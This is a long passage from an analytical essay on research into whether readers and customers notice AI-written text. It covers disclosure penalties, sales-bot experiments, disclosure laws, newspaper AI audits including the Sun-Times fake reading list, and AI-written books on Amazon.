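Ignorance of AI is a poor explanation for how participants judged Alex. In the study, 45.7 percent of them said they had used a chatbot to write or edit a message to someone else in the previous two weeks. Participants who knew more about these tools did not judge Alex differently. On average, participants guessed that 31.6 percent of Americans used chatbots for their messages at least once a week, so they knew the practice was common but did not apply that knowledge to the email they read.

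Lack of attention explains this better. The group told "it could be either" knew no more about Alex than the group told nothing. But reading a short description of chatbots and a reminder that Alex might have used one was enough to lower its average from 0.43 to 0.13. Without the reminder, the possibility apparently didn't occur to people. Zhu and Molnar also consider wishful thinking, since participants believed that their own friends, relatives and close colleagues used chatbots for messages less than the general public did. That explanation applies less to an insurance company, because customers have less reason to think well of it.

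*People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages* (Dolan, 2026) describes a second experiment that supported the finding. Seven months after the first, Zhu and Molnar recruited 654 other Americans and gave them a social media post about an internship, text messages apologizing for a canceled dinner, or a dating profile. People who heard nothing about the source again assumed that the sender had put in as much mental effort as a confirmed human writer. Those who knew about the AI gave lower ratings for effort and for how well the text reflected the sender's feelings, and these two judgments accounted for the whole drop in their opinion of the sender. Effort and sincerity are credence qualities here, meaning that the recipient values them but cannot verify them by rereading the message.

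Molnar told Dolan that the most surprising result was that heavy users of AI were no more likely than others to suspect it. In an article for The Conversation, Molnar adds that people who used generative AI at least every other day judged senders slightly less harshly when they knew the sender had used AI. When nobody mentioned AI, they assumed, like everyone else, that the author was human. Even Russell's experts knew they were looking for AI, so their scores don't show whether they would have suspected it without being prompted.

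Suspicion probably varies with the setting, and a company's messages differ from a friend's apology. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave some participants an AI-written policy argument with no named author and asked afterwards who had written it. Thirty-nine percent thought a human had, 31 percent thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. The question again prompted the suspicion, but the answers suggest that people do not firmly assume a human author once someone raises the issue.

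People in a live chat may not assume they are talking to a human. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which 98 percent of the people who chatted with an unlabeled bot about a policy issue said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI chatbot. A company that replaces its writers with AI is therefore more likely to go unnoticed than one that replaces its chat staff.

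AI use may also lower the perceived quality of work even when nobody discloses it. Knight, Bart and Yang (2025) studied Yelp restaurant reviews and Amazon product reviews and found that perceived quality was lower where they detected AI writing. The pattern held when they compared reviews by the same person before and after a change in AI use, though only for reviewers without an expert badge. Readers may have disliked the prose, or reviewers who turned to AI may have had less to say. In both cases, readers would have noticed a worse review without attributing it to AI.

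### How large the disclosure penalty is

The gap between 0.39 and −0.94 is an example of a *disclosure penalty*, the fall in people's rating of the same work, or of its author, once they learn that AI made it. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found this penalty in all 13 of their experiments on trust, which had more than 5,000 participants. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students trusted a professor 16 percent less after learning that the professor graded with AI. Investors trusted firms 18 percent less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20 percent less. Trust still fell when the disclosure said that AI had only proofread the work or that a person had reviewed its output, and when people were familiar with AI.

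The penalty for fiction is smaller but just as hard to reduce. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, reports 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, run between March 2023 and June 2024. Knowing or believing that AI had written a piece lowered readers' evaluations by 6.2 percent on average, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. Changing the story's perspective, giving the AI more human qualities and describing the work as a collaboration did not reliably reduce the effect. The researchers also used award-winning stories by human writers, as PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* reports. Readers rated the story lower even when told that the author had only used AI as a tool, which indicates that the label itself lowered the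 ratings.

Gallegos and colleagues found no significant penalty of this kind. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans read a GPT-4o argument for one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model wrote it, some that a human policy expert did, and some nothing about its author. The arguments raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. They were 1.04 points more persuasive with the human label than with the AI label. The margin of error ran from 0.80 points in the AI label's favor to 2.89 in the human label's, so a small penalty is possible. Disbelief does not explain the small difference, since 94.6 percent of the AI-label group believed the label.

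Labels also made no significant difference to how accurate people thought the arguments were, or to whether they would share them. However, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) found that labels did lower perceived accuracy, though their other effects were limited.

Gallegos and colleagues suggest that an argument built on facts and evidence is credible whoever wrote it. That would also explain why the penalty is much larger for emails than for fiction. A reader can enjoy a story no matter who wrote it, but a friend's thank-you note is worth little if the friend did not write it. If this is right, companies have the most reason to hide AI in products that customers buy for human attention, such as coaching or a sympathetic reply to a complaint.

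Koko, an online service where people give one another emotional support, let helpers send replies drafted with GPT-3, an OpenAI model that predates ChatGPT. Its co-founder, Rob Morris, wrote on Twitter in January 2023 that about 4,000 people had received support this way. He said that recipients rated the AI-assisted messages higher than purely human ones and waited half as long for them, but that the messages stopped working once people learned a machine had helped write them. Koko withdrew the feature.

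All of these results come from Morris's own account, not from a published experiment. When critics accused Koko of testing AI on vulnerable people without consent, Morris replied that Koko had not put people in conversation with GPT-3 without their knowledge. That reply is hard to reconcile with a story about what happened before and after people found out.

### When customers' money is at stake

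The most cited evidence on sales predates the current generation of AI. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to a sales call from a voice bot or a human worker. The customers came from a financial services company, according to INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, and the calls followed a tight script. Bots that did not identify themselves sold as much as proficient staff and four times as much as inexperienced staff. When bots identified themselves before the conversation began, purchases fell by more than 79.7 percent.

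The bot was equally competent whether or not customers knew it was a machine, but those who knew were curt with it and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. The drop was smaller if the disclosure came late in the call or if the customer had used AI before. Far more people have used AI now, so a repeat of the experiment might well find a smaller drop.

In the nearest successor, *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026), a voice bot called 11,000 drivers for YunYou Freight, a large Chinese platform that matches truck drivers with loads. Drivers were about 11 percent less likely to respond when the bot disclosed its identity at the start. Adding interjections and filler words to its speech raised responses by 5.6 percent and made conversations 24.9 percent longer. These additions helped even when the bot had disclosed its identity,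 and the platform has since been adopting them. The drivers may have been more forgiving than Luo's customers because the bot was offering them work. The study's manuscript number dates from 2022, so it adds little evidence about newer technology despite its publication date.

A more recent experiment, reported in *When AI Disclosure Backfires* by Choi, Ghose and colleagues, tested labels on text. It followed 152,634 users of a car-selling website in Asia, where the average car cost about $62,000, from November 2024 to August 2025. Some users saw no summary of other buyers' reviews. The rest saw a balanced or entirely positive summary with an "AI-Generated" label, a "Human Editor-Generated" label or no label.

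On balanced summaries, the AI label raised the rate of dealer appointments from 2.51 to 2.97 percent but reduced purchases. Shoppers bought 38 cars with the AI label, 70 with no label and 97 with the human label. Choi and colleagues think shoppers believed that AI had processed a great many reviews, which made the car's listed strengths and weaknesses more convincing, and that the weaknesses mattered more when it was time to pay. They don't attribute the drop in purchases to distrust. On entirely positive summaries, the AI label made almost no difference to purchases, with 87 cars sold against 85.

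In *Generative AI as a market intermediary*, Holtz (2026) doubts that the pattern is general, because it rests on a couple of the seven groups and comparing so many groups makes chance findings more likely. The numbers of cars are also small. Neither newer experiment repeats Luo's test with a sales agent built on a current language model, so the 79.7 percent is best read as the upper end of the losses companies have had from disclosure, not as a forecast.

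### What a company gains by saying nothing

Customers usually respond less favorably to a company that discloses its use of AI, but they treat one that says nothing roughly as they would if people had done the work. Using AI may also be profitable. *Generative AI and Firm Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports field experiments with an online retailer in which adding generative AI raised sales by up to 16.3 percent.

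*The AI penalty and disclosure paradox*, by Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins, reports an experiment with 547 people. Participants thought it important for writers to disclose AI use, yet they rated a work email or social media post as less trustworthy, authentic and useful when they learned that AI had been involved. Sahebi and colleagues warn that this gives writers a perverse incentive not to disclose it.

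Economists have a standard reason to expect such silence to break down, provided buyers draw conclusions from it. Sellers of the better product have an incentive to advertise that fact, so buyers infer that sellers who say nothing have a worse one, and eventually only the worst sellers stay silent. With AI, a newspaper that still employs reporters would say so, and readers would grow suspicious of newspapers that did not. Zhu and Molnar's participants, however, drew no such conclusions from silence. Alex's impression score was no higher with an assurance of human authorship (0.39) than without one (0.43), so a writer who hadn't used AI had nothing to gain from saying so. The human label on the car website is a partial exception because it was associated with more purchases than no label, but the statistical evidence for that difference is weak.

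### Whether the risk of exposure changes the calculation

A common reply is that getting caught using AI does more harm than admitting it, and the relevant experiments mostly support this. Schilke told Ober that trust falls furthest when a third party exposes the AI use, and Schilke and Reimann repeat the point in the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*. In a preliminary result from Choi and Zo, 60 people similarly felt more betrayed when other users exposed AI content than when the platform labeled it.

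But a company pays the cost of disclosure every time, and the cost of exposure only if someone reveals its use of AI. Suppose disclosure loses it an amount *D*, exposure would lose it *E*, and the probability of exposure is *q*. Silence costs *q* × *E* on average, so disclosure is cheaper only if *q* is greater than *D* ÷ *E*. If exposure costs twice as much as disclosure, disclosure is cheaper only when the probability of exposure is above one half.

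When disclosing AI reduces sales as much as it did in Luo's experiment, the threat of exposure gives a company almost no reason to disclose. Even if exposure ended all sales, the company would do better to keep quiet unless the chance of exposure was above about 80 percent. The threat matters more when disclosure reduces responses by only 11 percent, as on the freight platform. If exposure halved that company's responses, disclosure would be worthwhile once the chance of exposure reached 22 percent.

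The reply is somewhat stronger over longer periods, because a 10 percent chance of exposure each year becomes a 41 percent chance over five years, and later readers can check published text with better detectors. But the company keeps what it earned in the meantime and can choose to disclose later, when customers may mind less.

Neither *q* nor *E* looks large in Thy's case. The show ran for about six months before a journalist with a tip exposed it, and the station's total audience then grew. Ordinary customers add little to *q*, because they seldom think of AI unprompted and are right only about 59 percent of the time when asked. Insiders, journalists and researchers with detection software add more, so they are the greater risk to a company that fears exposure. A manager who hears only from customers may reasonably conclude that nobody minds the use of AI.

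### What companies now have to disclose

Laws can give companies a reason to disclose their use of AI by fining those that don't. The broadest such law is Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation in force since 27 July, postponed other parts of the act but did not change that date, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover (Faegre Drinker, 2026).

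Three of the article's duties matter for substitution:

- Providers of chatbots and other systems that deal directly with people must make sure that users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious from the context, as Lexology's *European Commission Publishes Final Guidelines on AI Transparency Obligations* summarizes it.
- Providers of systems that generate text, sound, images or video must mark the output in a form that software can read. The amendment gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply.
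- Companies that publish deepfakes, meaning realistic AI imitations of real people, places or events, must label them. They must also label AI-generated text on matters of public interest, but only if no person has reviewed it or taken editorial control, according to CADE's *European Commission publishes guidance on AI Act transparency requirements*.

The chatbot duty would apply to a sales bot like Luo's, and the disclosure has to come by the first interaction, so the company could not weaken its effect by waiting until late in the call. The rules for published text are much looser. A newspaper can replace a reporter with AI without telling readers, as long as an editor reviews the article and the paper takes responsibility for it. A novel or a language lesson will usually fall outside "matters of public interest". Its text should carry the machine-readable mark, but readers won't see it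 or have any reason to look for it. A support agent who pastes in a chatbot's answer is probably outside the chatbot duty too, because the customer is still corresponding with a person. Deepfakes made before 2 August 2026 need no label, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*.

The United States has no general federal duty to label AI output. The Federal Trade Commission's 2024 rule on consumer reviews bans fake ones, including those written by AI, but does not require companies to label AI text in general. The main state laws deal with conversations:

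- California has since 2019 prohibited the use of an online bot to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote.
- Maine prohibits businesses from using a chatbot in a way that could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human, unless they clearly say that it is not.
- Utah requires most businesses to admit to using AI only when a customer clearly asks. People in licensed occupations must volunteer it in high-risk interactions, such as those involving medical or financial advice.

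California will go further in 2027, when a law, AB 1609, bars large businesses from letting a chatbot pass as human, according to Aissist, which sells AI for customer service. Aissist also cites a 2026 survey by Twilio, a communications company, in which 81 percent of brands said their AI identifies itself immediately, but only 22 percent of consumers agreed. Some consumers may have missed a notice, and some brands may have overstated how promptly their AI identifies itself.

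Utah's general rule helps only customers who already suspect AI, and Zhu and Molnar's participants did not suspect it. None of the three state laws covers AI-written articles, novels or lessons, because their readers are not having a conversation.

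## AI-written articles in American newspapers

American newspapers can largely decide whether to disclose AI use to readers, and few do. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) gives the most thorough count of how much AI text these newspapers publish. It was presented in July 2026 at ACL, a leading conference on language technology. Three of its eight authors also ran the experiment with the five expert readers.

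Between 15 June and 15 September 2025, the researchers collected 186,507 articles from the websites of 1,528 newspapers. About twice a week, they visited each paper's news feed and downloaded up to 50 recent articles. They ran every article through Pangram, the commercial detector that did about as well as Gemini 4 Carbon in the tests described earlier. Pangram flagged 17,059 articles, or 9.1 percent. It labeled 5.2 percent of all articles AI-generated and 3.9 percent mixed.

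The researchers started from a list of 6,175 newspaper websites and dropped those that were unreachable or had no working feed. The sample is therefore large but not random, and it leaves out print-only papers.

### How Pangram labels an article

Pangram splits an article into segments, estimates the probability that AI wrote each one, and combines the estimates into an overall score and a label. The researchers merged Pangram's seven labels into three. "Human-written" includes articles that Pangram called unlikely to be AI, and "AI-generated" includes those it called highly likely to be AI. "Mixed" covers the rest, including articles in which Pangram confidently attributed some passages to a person and others to AI, as well as articles it called only "possibly" or "likely" AI.

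A mixed label doesn't show what the AI did. A reporter may have written the article and had a chatbot tidy a few paragraphs, or a chatbot may have written a draft that an editor half rewrote. The AI text may also come from outside the newspaper. Pangram flagged quotations in 1,376 articles, most of which it otherwise judged human-written, probably because press officers and other sources now write their statements with AI. A reporter who quotes such a statement isn't using AI to replace anyone's work.

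Even articles labeled AI-generated may contain human reporting. Among flagged articles with at least one quotation of more than 50 words, 76.1 percent had one that Pangram classified as human-written, although the program is less reliable on short passages. In many cases, a reporter may have done the interviews and then used AI to write the article.

Pangram's maker reports a false-alarm rate of 0.001 percent on news, or one human-written article in 100,000. An outside test by Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas found 0.08 percent. Russell and colleagues tested Pangram on 5,029 opinion articles that three national newspapers had published before December 2022, when almost nobody was writing with ChatGPT yet. It flagged five, or 0.10 percent. Even at that rate, fewer than 200 of the 17,059 flagged articles would be false alarms.

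Pangram might wrongly flag a small paper's notices and match reports more often than carefully edited opinion articles. But it flagged essentially none of the articles that ten reporters wrote for mostly smaller papers before ChatGPT, which offers some reassurance.

The researchers also ran 1,000 of the articles through a competing detector, GPTZero. It agreed with Pangram on 490 of the 500 articles Pangram had labeled human-written, but on only 392 of the 500 Pangram had labeled AI-generated. The researchers think the two programs treat mixed text differently. That explanation is only partly convincing, because they counted GPTZero's "mixed" labels as agreement, so GPTZero must have labeled the other 108 articles fully human. Still, the disagreements would hardly change the total number of articles labeled AI-generated, because human-written articles are so much more common that the 2 percent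 flagged only by GPTZero would more than replace the AI-generated ones it missed. The overall count is therefore more dependable than the label on any one article.

Four of the eight authors worked for Pangram, according to Maryland Today's *AI Use in Newspapers Is Widespread, Uneven and Rarely Disclosed*. They had a commercial interest in its detector looking accurate and the problem looking large, so the outside test and the comparison with GPTZero are more important.

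### Where the AI text was

| Group of articles | Share flagged as AI-generated or mixed |
|---|---|
| Newspapers with a print circulation above 100,000 | 1.7% |
| Newspapers with a smaller circulation | 9.3% |
| Weather | 27.7% |
| Science and technology | 16.1% |
| Health | 11.7% |
| Crime, law and justice | 5.2% |
| Conflict and war | 4.3% |
| Owned by Boone Newsmedia or CherryRoad Media | over 15% each |
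| Owned by Hearst or Nash Holdings | under 1% each |
| In English | 8.0% |
| In other languages | 31.0% |

A minority of small newspapers publish a great deal of AI text and pull up the average for small papers. Pangram flagged 2.9 percent of articles in the median small newspaper and 1.75 percent in the median large one, a difference that was not significant in a rank-based statistical test. One outlet in the sample, the Argonaut, turned out to be entirely AI-generated. Its reporters were AI personas, and the researchers could find no details about any of its staff.

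Owners also differ in the topics they use AI for. Pangram flagged 81 percent of weather articles at Advance Publications. At Boone, it flagged 67.7 percent of science and technology articles and 55.7 percent of lifestyle and leisure articles.

About 80 percent of the flagged articles in languages other than English were in Spanish. The researchers had GPT-4.1 translate 300 English articles into 12 languages to find out whether machine translation was setting off Pangram, the detector. Translation caused Pangram to miss AI writing more often than to flag human writing wrongly. After translation into Spanish, Pangram wrongly flagged 4 of the 100 human-written articles. That is far above its usual error rate but much too low to explain a figure of 31 percent. The researchers didn't test other translation programs or human translators.

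That summer, Pangram flagged 4.6 percent of opinion articles in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, but only 0.7 percent of news articles. Most writers of the flagged opinion pieces were occasional contributors, including senators and chief executives. The detector rarely flagged regular columnists. Some editors at these newspapers may have been as unaware of the AI use as their readers were.

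The ten reporters whose older work served as a check are not typical, because the researchers chose them for having at least three flagged articles each. Nine had at least ten years' experience. Pangram flagged 15.7 percent of their articles from 2023 and 40.4 percent of those from 2025. The flagged articles named fewer people and places, and one reporter's had more than eleven times as many em dashes as before. A loyal reader could have compared the flagged articles with years of earlier work, but the researchers did not survey readers. They emailed the reporters they could reach and got no reply.

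### Disclosure and false claims

In the first version of the audit, the researchers checked 100 flagged articles by hand and found that five disclosed the use of AI. They later expanded the check to 200 articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that seven did. They found no public AI policy at 186 of the 200 newspapers, and two of the other 14 prohibited AI.

The exceptions show that a short note is enough to disclose AI use. *Study claims 9% of US newspaper articles at least partly AI generated* (Tobitt, 2025) quotes the note under a weather story on PennLive, an Advance site. According to the note, generative AI produced "an initial draft of this story" and staff reviewed and edited it.

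The researchers also checked the facts in 100 articles labeled AI-generated and 100 labeled human-written. They found at least one false or invented claim in 41 of the AI-generated articles and in 5 of the human-written ones. AI may not account for the whole difference, because a newspaper with few editors may both use more AI and catch fewer mistakes of any kind.

The false claims vary in how easily a reader could have spotted them. One article said that 52 percent of American women are on Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, when the true figure is 19 percent. Another quoted officials at a meeting of local commissioners, but most of the quotations don't appear in the transcript. This is a credence problem, like the council report with the missing vote. In an article about its own history, a newspaper claimed to appear in print five days a week, though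 every subscriber could have known that it appears only twice.

### A reading list of books that don't exist

The best-known case of AI text in an American newspaper came a month before the audit began. On Sunday 18 May 2025, the *Chicago Sun-Times* included *Heat Index*, a 64-page summer guide that the *Philadelphia Inquirer* had published three days earlier. Axios' *Sun-Times fallout* (2025) points out that the cover carried the *Sun-Times* name and did not show that another company had made the contents. A freelance writer, Marco Buscaglia, had written most of it for King Features, a syndicate that sells comics, columns and special sections to newspapers. Hearst owns King Features, but Hearst's newspapers had some of the lowest rates of AI use in the audit.

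One page recommended 15 books for the summer. None of the first ten was a real book by the author named. The first was *Tidewater Dreams*, supposedly a climate novel by Isabel Allende, and others were attributed to Andy Weir, Min Jin Lee and Percival Everett, who had just won the Pulitzer Prize. The descriptions were plausible to anyone who didn't know the authors' work, according to Gizmodo's *Chicago Paper Publishes ‘Summer Reading List’ of Fake Books Created With AI*, and several mentioned the author's real earlier books.

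A book podcaster known as Tina noticed first and posted a picture of the page. *Sun-Times in AI flap* (Miller, 2025) quotes a report by the technology site *404 Media* that she posted it on Threads, while Futurism says Instagram. The novelist Rachael King shared it on Bluesky, and it spread widely on the morning of Tuesday 20 May. The *Sun-Times* first replied in public at 10:17 that morning, according to the timestamp in Mediaite's *Chicago Sun-Times Apologizes to Readers for AI-Created Summer Reading List*. By the end of the day, Buscaglia had admitted to *404 Media* that he had used AI and failed to check the result, and the newspaper had confirmed it.

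An admission came two days after the list was published in Chicago, compared with about six months for Thy. Readers in Philadelphia got the list three days earlier, but if any of them noticed the fake books before the weekend, it didn't become news.

The companies that sold the list to readers had bought it themselves and had not noticed that it was made with AI. King Features had a strict policy against using AI to create content and said that Buscaglia had not disclosed using it. 404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times* reports that Chicago Public Media, the nonprofit that owns the *Sun-Times*, admitted that nobody there had reviewed the supplement. It had never reviewed inserts from King Features because it assumed that the syndicate did. Bauder's *Newspaper fires writer who used AI to create a summer reading list* (2025) reports that the *Inquirer*'s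 publisher said its newsroom had no part in the supplement either.

The companies responded quickly. King Features dropped Buscaglia, and both newspapers removed the supplement from their digital editions. The *Sun-Times* did not charge subscribers for it. According to PRNEWS's *News Outlets Respond to AI-Generated Summer Reading List Insert*, the *Sun-Times* also promised to identify licensed material and hold it to the newspaper's own editorial standards. The *Inquirer* said it was looking for better ways to vet supplements. A commenter on Miller's blog noticed that the *Sun-Times* had promised to say where licensed material came from, but not to ensure that a person had written it.

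The *Sun-Times* had good reasons to act fast. It depends partly on donations, and had printed an appeal for readers' old cars on the page opposite the list. A fifth of its staff had taken buyouts two months earlier, so its remaining journalists were already worried about their jobs. Their union called the supplement "slop syndication" and said it threatened members' work as well as readers' trust. Subscribers complained too, including one quoted in WBHM's *How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers*, who asked what the point was of paying for a printed newspaper that included "AI slop".

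### Why the books gave it away

Other pages of *Heat Index* contained false claims that readers didn't bring to public attention. Reporters found these claims only after the reading list had given them a reason to look. An article on hammocks quoted a professor of leisure studies at the University of Colorado, but 404 Media could find no trace of her research paper. Another article mentioned a food anthropologist whom *The Guardian* couldn't find in Cornell University's staff directory, PEN America reports. According to eWeek, *The Atlantic* then identified many other invented experts, quotations and citations.

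The same supplement included an invented professor of leisure studies and an invented novel attributed to Isabel Allende. The novel was easier to recognize as fake because far more people know Allende's work than know who teaches leisure studies, and some of them make podcasts about books. Writers could also confirm that they had not written the books credited to them, as Min Jin Lee and Rebecca Makkai did on social media. Anyone who doubted the story could check a title in seconds.

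At least one reader says he noticed the style. In a comment on Miller's blog, he wrote that the supplement had struck him on the Sunday evening as "kind of generic and AI-like", but that he had wondered whether he could tell the difference. He wrote this after the news broke, so he may be remembering his suspicion as stronger than it was. If his account is accurate, he detected AI without being prompted, but nothing came of it because he had only an impression, whereas the podcaster had ten titles that anyone could look up.

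Some readers wrongly believed the books on the list were real. 404 Media reports that library patrons asked Eddie Kristan, a reference librarian, for them over the summer. Those patrons may never have heard about the scandal, or may have seen the titles repeated elsewhere.

Reporters did the checking in two earlier scandals, both of which came to light in 2023. Futurism broke the story that *Sports Illustrated* had published product reviews under the names of authors who did not exist, and it documented factual errors in AI-written articles on CNET, a technology news site. Gannett, a large newspaper owner, also paused an experiment with AI sports stories after people found errors in them, according to Bauder.

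Readers may well have found some of these articles bland, but an editor can dismiss a complaint about bland prose as a matter of taste. An editor can't use that reason to dismiss proof that an author or book doesn't exist.

### Thousands of flagged articles and a few scandals

Pangram flagged 17,059 articles in one summer, while American news organizations have had ten or fewer widely known AI scandals. That is less than one scandal per thousand flagged articles, but the ratio does not measure how often readers detect AI. Readers may have complained about AI in letters, calls and cancellations that only the newspapers see. Much of the AI use may also have been harmless, such as drafting an accurate weather forecast or correcting a reporter's grammar. The two counts also cover different material, since the audit collected online articles and the reading list was part of a print supplement.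 To measure detection, researchers would have to match flagged articles with the complaints each newspaper received about them.

The false claims are harder to dismiss as harmless. If the 100 AI-generated articles that the researchers checked are typical, about 4,000 of the fully AI-generated articles in the sample contained at least one false claim. Because the check was small, the true number could be anywhere from about 3,000 to 5,000. Some of the errors may have been quietly corrected. Still, thousands of articles contained a false claim that a reader could in principle have looked up, and very few became public scandals. Readers have a stronger complaint when they can cite a checkable error, but most such errors evidently go unchecked or unreported.

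The size of the audience is one likely reason. Suppose one reader in 10,000 would recognise a particular false claim and complain about it. A newspaper with 100,000 readers would almost certainly have at least one such reader, but a paper with 5,000 would have only a 39 percent chance. About 40 percent of the audited articles with circulation data came from papers that print between 1,000 and 7,000 copies. Small papers use AI more on average, and fewer people there could catch a mistake. Russell and colleagues note that print readers also can't copy a passage into a search engine to check it.

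Readers who spot an error also have trouble attributing it to AI, because newspapers made mistakes long before AI. At the error rates found in the audit, about a third of the articles with a false claim would be fully AI-generated, and most of the rest would be human-written. This estimate is rough because it depends on errors in only five human-written articles. It suggests that a reader who blames AI for a false claim would be right more often than one who judges by style, who would be right about one time in eight. But the natural assumption that a reporter was careless is still the better guess. An imaginary novel by a living author is different, because hardly any human reviewer would make that mistake. Subscribers who read that their twice-weekly newspaper came out five days a week could easily see the error, but nothing about it pointed to AI.

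## AI-written books on Amazon, and a novel its publisher withdrew

The audit of American newspapers measured how much AI text they published, but not how readers responded. Responses are easier to study on Amazon, where researchers can estimate a book's sales and read reviews from some of its buyers.

Amazon asks authors about AI but doesn't pass the answers on to customers. Since September 2023, anyone who uses Kindle Direct Publishing, its self-publishing service, has had to tell the company if a book contains AI-generated text, images or translations. Amazon's definition, quoted in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026), covers anything an AI tool created, "even if you applied substantial edits afterwards". Authors who wrote the text themselves and used AI only to improve it don't have to report it. The rule was still in force in November 2026,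 according to Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026). The same article reports that Coral Hart, a novelist who told *The Guardian* she had written 370 novels with AI since 2025, advises other authors who use AI not to disclose it.

### What sold

The best sales figures come from *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The sample was 14,419 randomly chosen self-published novels, more than half of them romances, published on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. None of the books disclosed whether they contained AI text. A large publisher supplied daily sales figures up to June 2026.

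The researchers ran each book's full text through Pangram, the detector used in the newspaper audit, and calculated the share of passages it did not label human-written. They called the AI text "substantial" if that share was above 25 percent. The table covers each book's pre-orders and first 90 days on sale.

| AI text detected | Share of titles | Share of sales | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
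| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Light (up to 25% of passages) | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Substantial (over 25% of passages) | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

On average, compared with books containing no AI text, books with light AI text sold about 17 percent fewer copies and books with substantial AI text sold about half as many. Books that were more than half AI text did slightly worse still, accounting for 15.0 percent of titles but 7.9 percent of sales.

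These novels sell poorly on average, but some sell well enough to reward their producers. The most successful one sold 80,431 copies in its first year and took in $643,000 before Amazon's commission. Books with substantial AI text made up almost none of the sample's sales in early 2023 and about 20 percent by the second quarter of 2026. Whatever dislike buyers felt was too weak to stop that growth. But the growth isn't evidence that buyers came to like the average AI novel more, because such books also made up a growing share of new releases.

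The sample makes AI books look somewhat better than they are, because Chakrabarty and colleagues left out titles that had hardly sold, and Reimers and Waldfogel found that most AI books attract very few readers.

### Whether weaker sales mean that readers noticed

Sales could be this low because readers recognize AI text and avoid it, because they find the books dull without ever thinking about AI, or because the authors would have sold few copies anyway.

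Most people who buy a novel in its first three months have seen only the cover, the description, and perhaps some reviews and a free sample, though many already know the author. Chakrabarty and colleagues think the samples are too short for most readers to recognize AI text. If so, early sales depend more on an author's following and marketing than on anyone's judgment of the prose.

Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that the number of new ebooks on Amazon rose from about 100,000 a month in 2022 to more than 300,000 in late 2025. According to FlowingData (2026), Amazon says its own figures show less growth but would not share them. Reimers and Waldfogel ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 books through Pangram, an AI detector, and counted a book as AI if Pangram flagged any of the preview. By that measure, AI books passed 60 percent of new releases during 2025. That share is far higher than among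 the novels, partly because it also covers books that almost nobody buys and nonfiction such as travel guides and computer manuals, where AI is especially common.

The AI books averaged 5.9 customer ratings each, and the human-written books averaged 81.9. That comparison is unfair to the AI books because many of the human-written ones came out between 2020 and 2022 and had years longer to collect ratings. After adjusting for age and comparing books in the same category and release month, Reimers and Waldfogel still found that AI books received 61 percent fewer ratings. Readers also gave the AI books fewer stars, an average of 4.22 compared with 4.46 for the human-written books.

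Much of the gap in the number of ratings reflects which authors use AI. In a separate set of books that let them follow authors over time, Reimers and Waldfogel found that inexperienced authors, and those whose earlier books had attracted fewer readers, were more likely to adopt it. When they compared books by the same author, just over a third of the gap remained. Some of that remainder could come from readers recognizing AI, weaker writing, or authors putting less effort into promoting books they wrote quickly.

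The quarter-star difference is better evidence of disappointment, since people usually rate a book after at least starting it. But star ratings don't include reasons, so they can't show whether readers blamed AI.

The two economists first used "quality" to mean whatever leads people to buy a book. The current version of their paper, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), has "Usage" in the title instead, which describes the measure better. Their demand model implied that AI books made consumers about 7 percent better off in 2025, a gain they call modest in the current version. They infer what books are worth to people from which ones people choose, so the estimate leaves out any loss to a customer who would have refused a book had she known how the author produced it.

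The sales data also cannot show what would happen if buyers knew that AI was used. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that not disclosing the use of AI may give these books an advantage, but say they lack the data to test this.

### What disappointed reviewers wrote

Customers explain their ratings in written reviews. In *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Victor Dibia, an independent researcher, studied 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 books from Amazon's bestseller lists in eight categories, ranging from generative AI to gardening. Any reviewers who mentioned AI did so unprompted.

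Dibia had GPT-5.2 score each review from 1 to 10 for how strongly it expressed a suspicion that AI had written the book. Many of the books are about AI, so Dibia instructed the model not to give a high score just because of the subject. Dibia flagged reviews that scored 5 or more. A second model, Grok-4-1, gave the same score as GPT-5.2 to 99.2 percent of the reviews it checked, but such high agreement is easy to reach when nearly all reviews score 1. Dibia also read all 38 flagged reviews and 12 others without seeing the scores, and disagreed with GPT-5.2 about only one.

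The 38 flagged reviews are 4.4 percent of the total. On a closer reading, two contained no accusation about AI. In one, from November 2018, four years before ChatGPT, the reviewer speculated that someone other than the named author had written the book. Without those two, the figure is 4.2 percent, and the self-help category has no accusations.

In the generative AI category, 35.1 percent of the critical reviews were flagged, compared with less than 6 percent in every other category. The 13 flagged reviews, out of 37, were all about three books, so the high percentage is weak evidence about the category as a whole.

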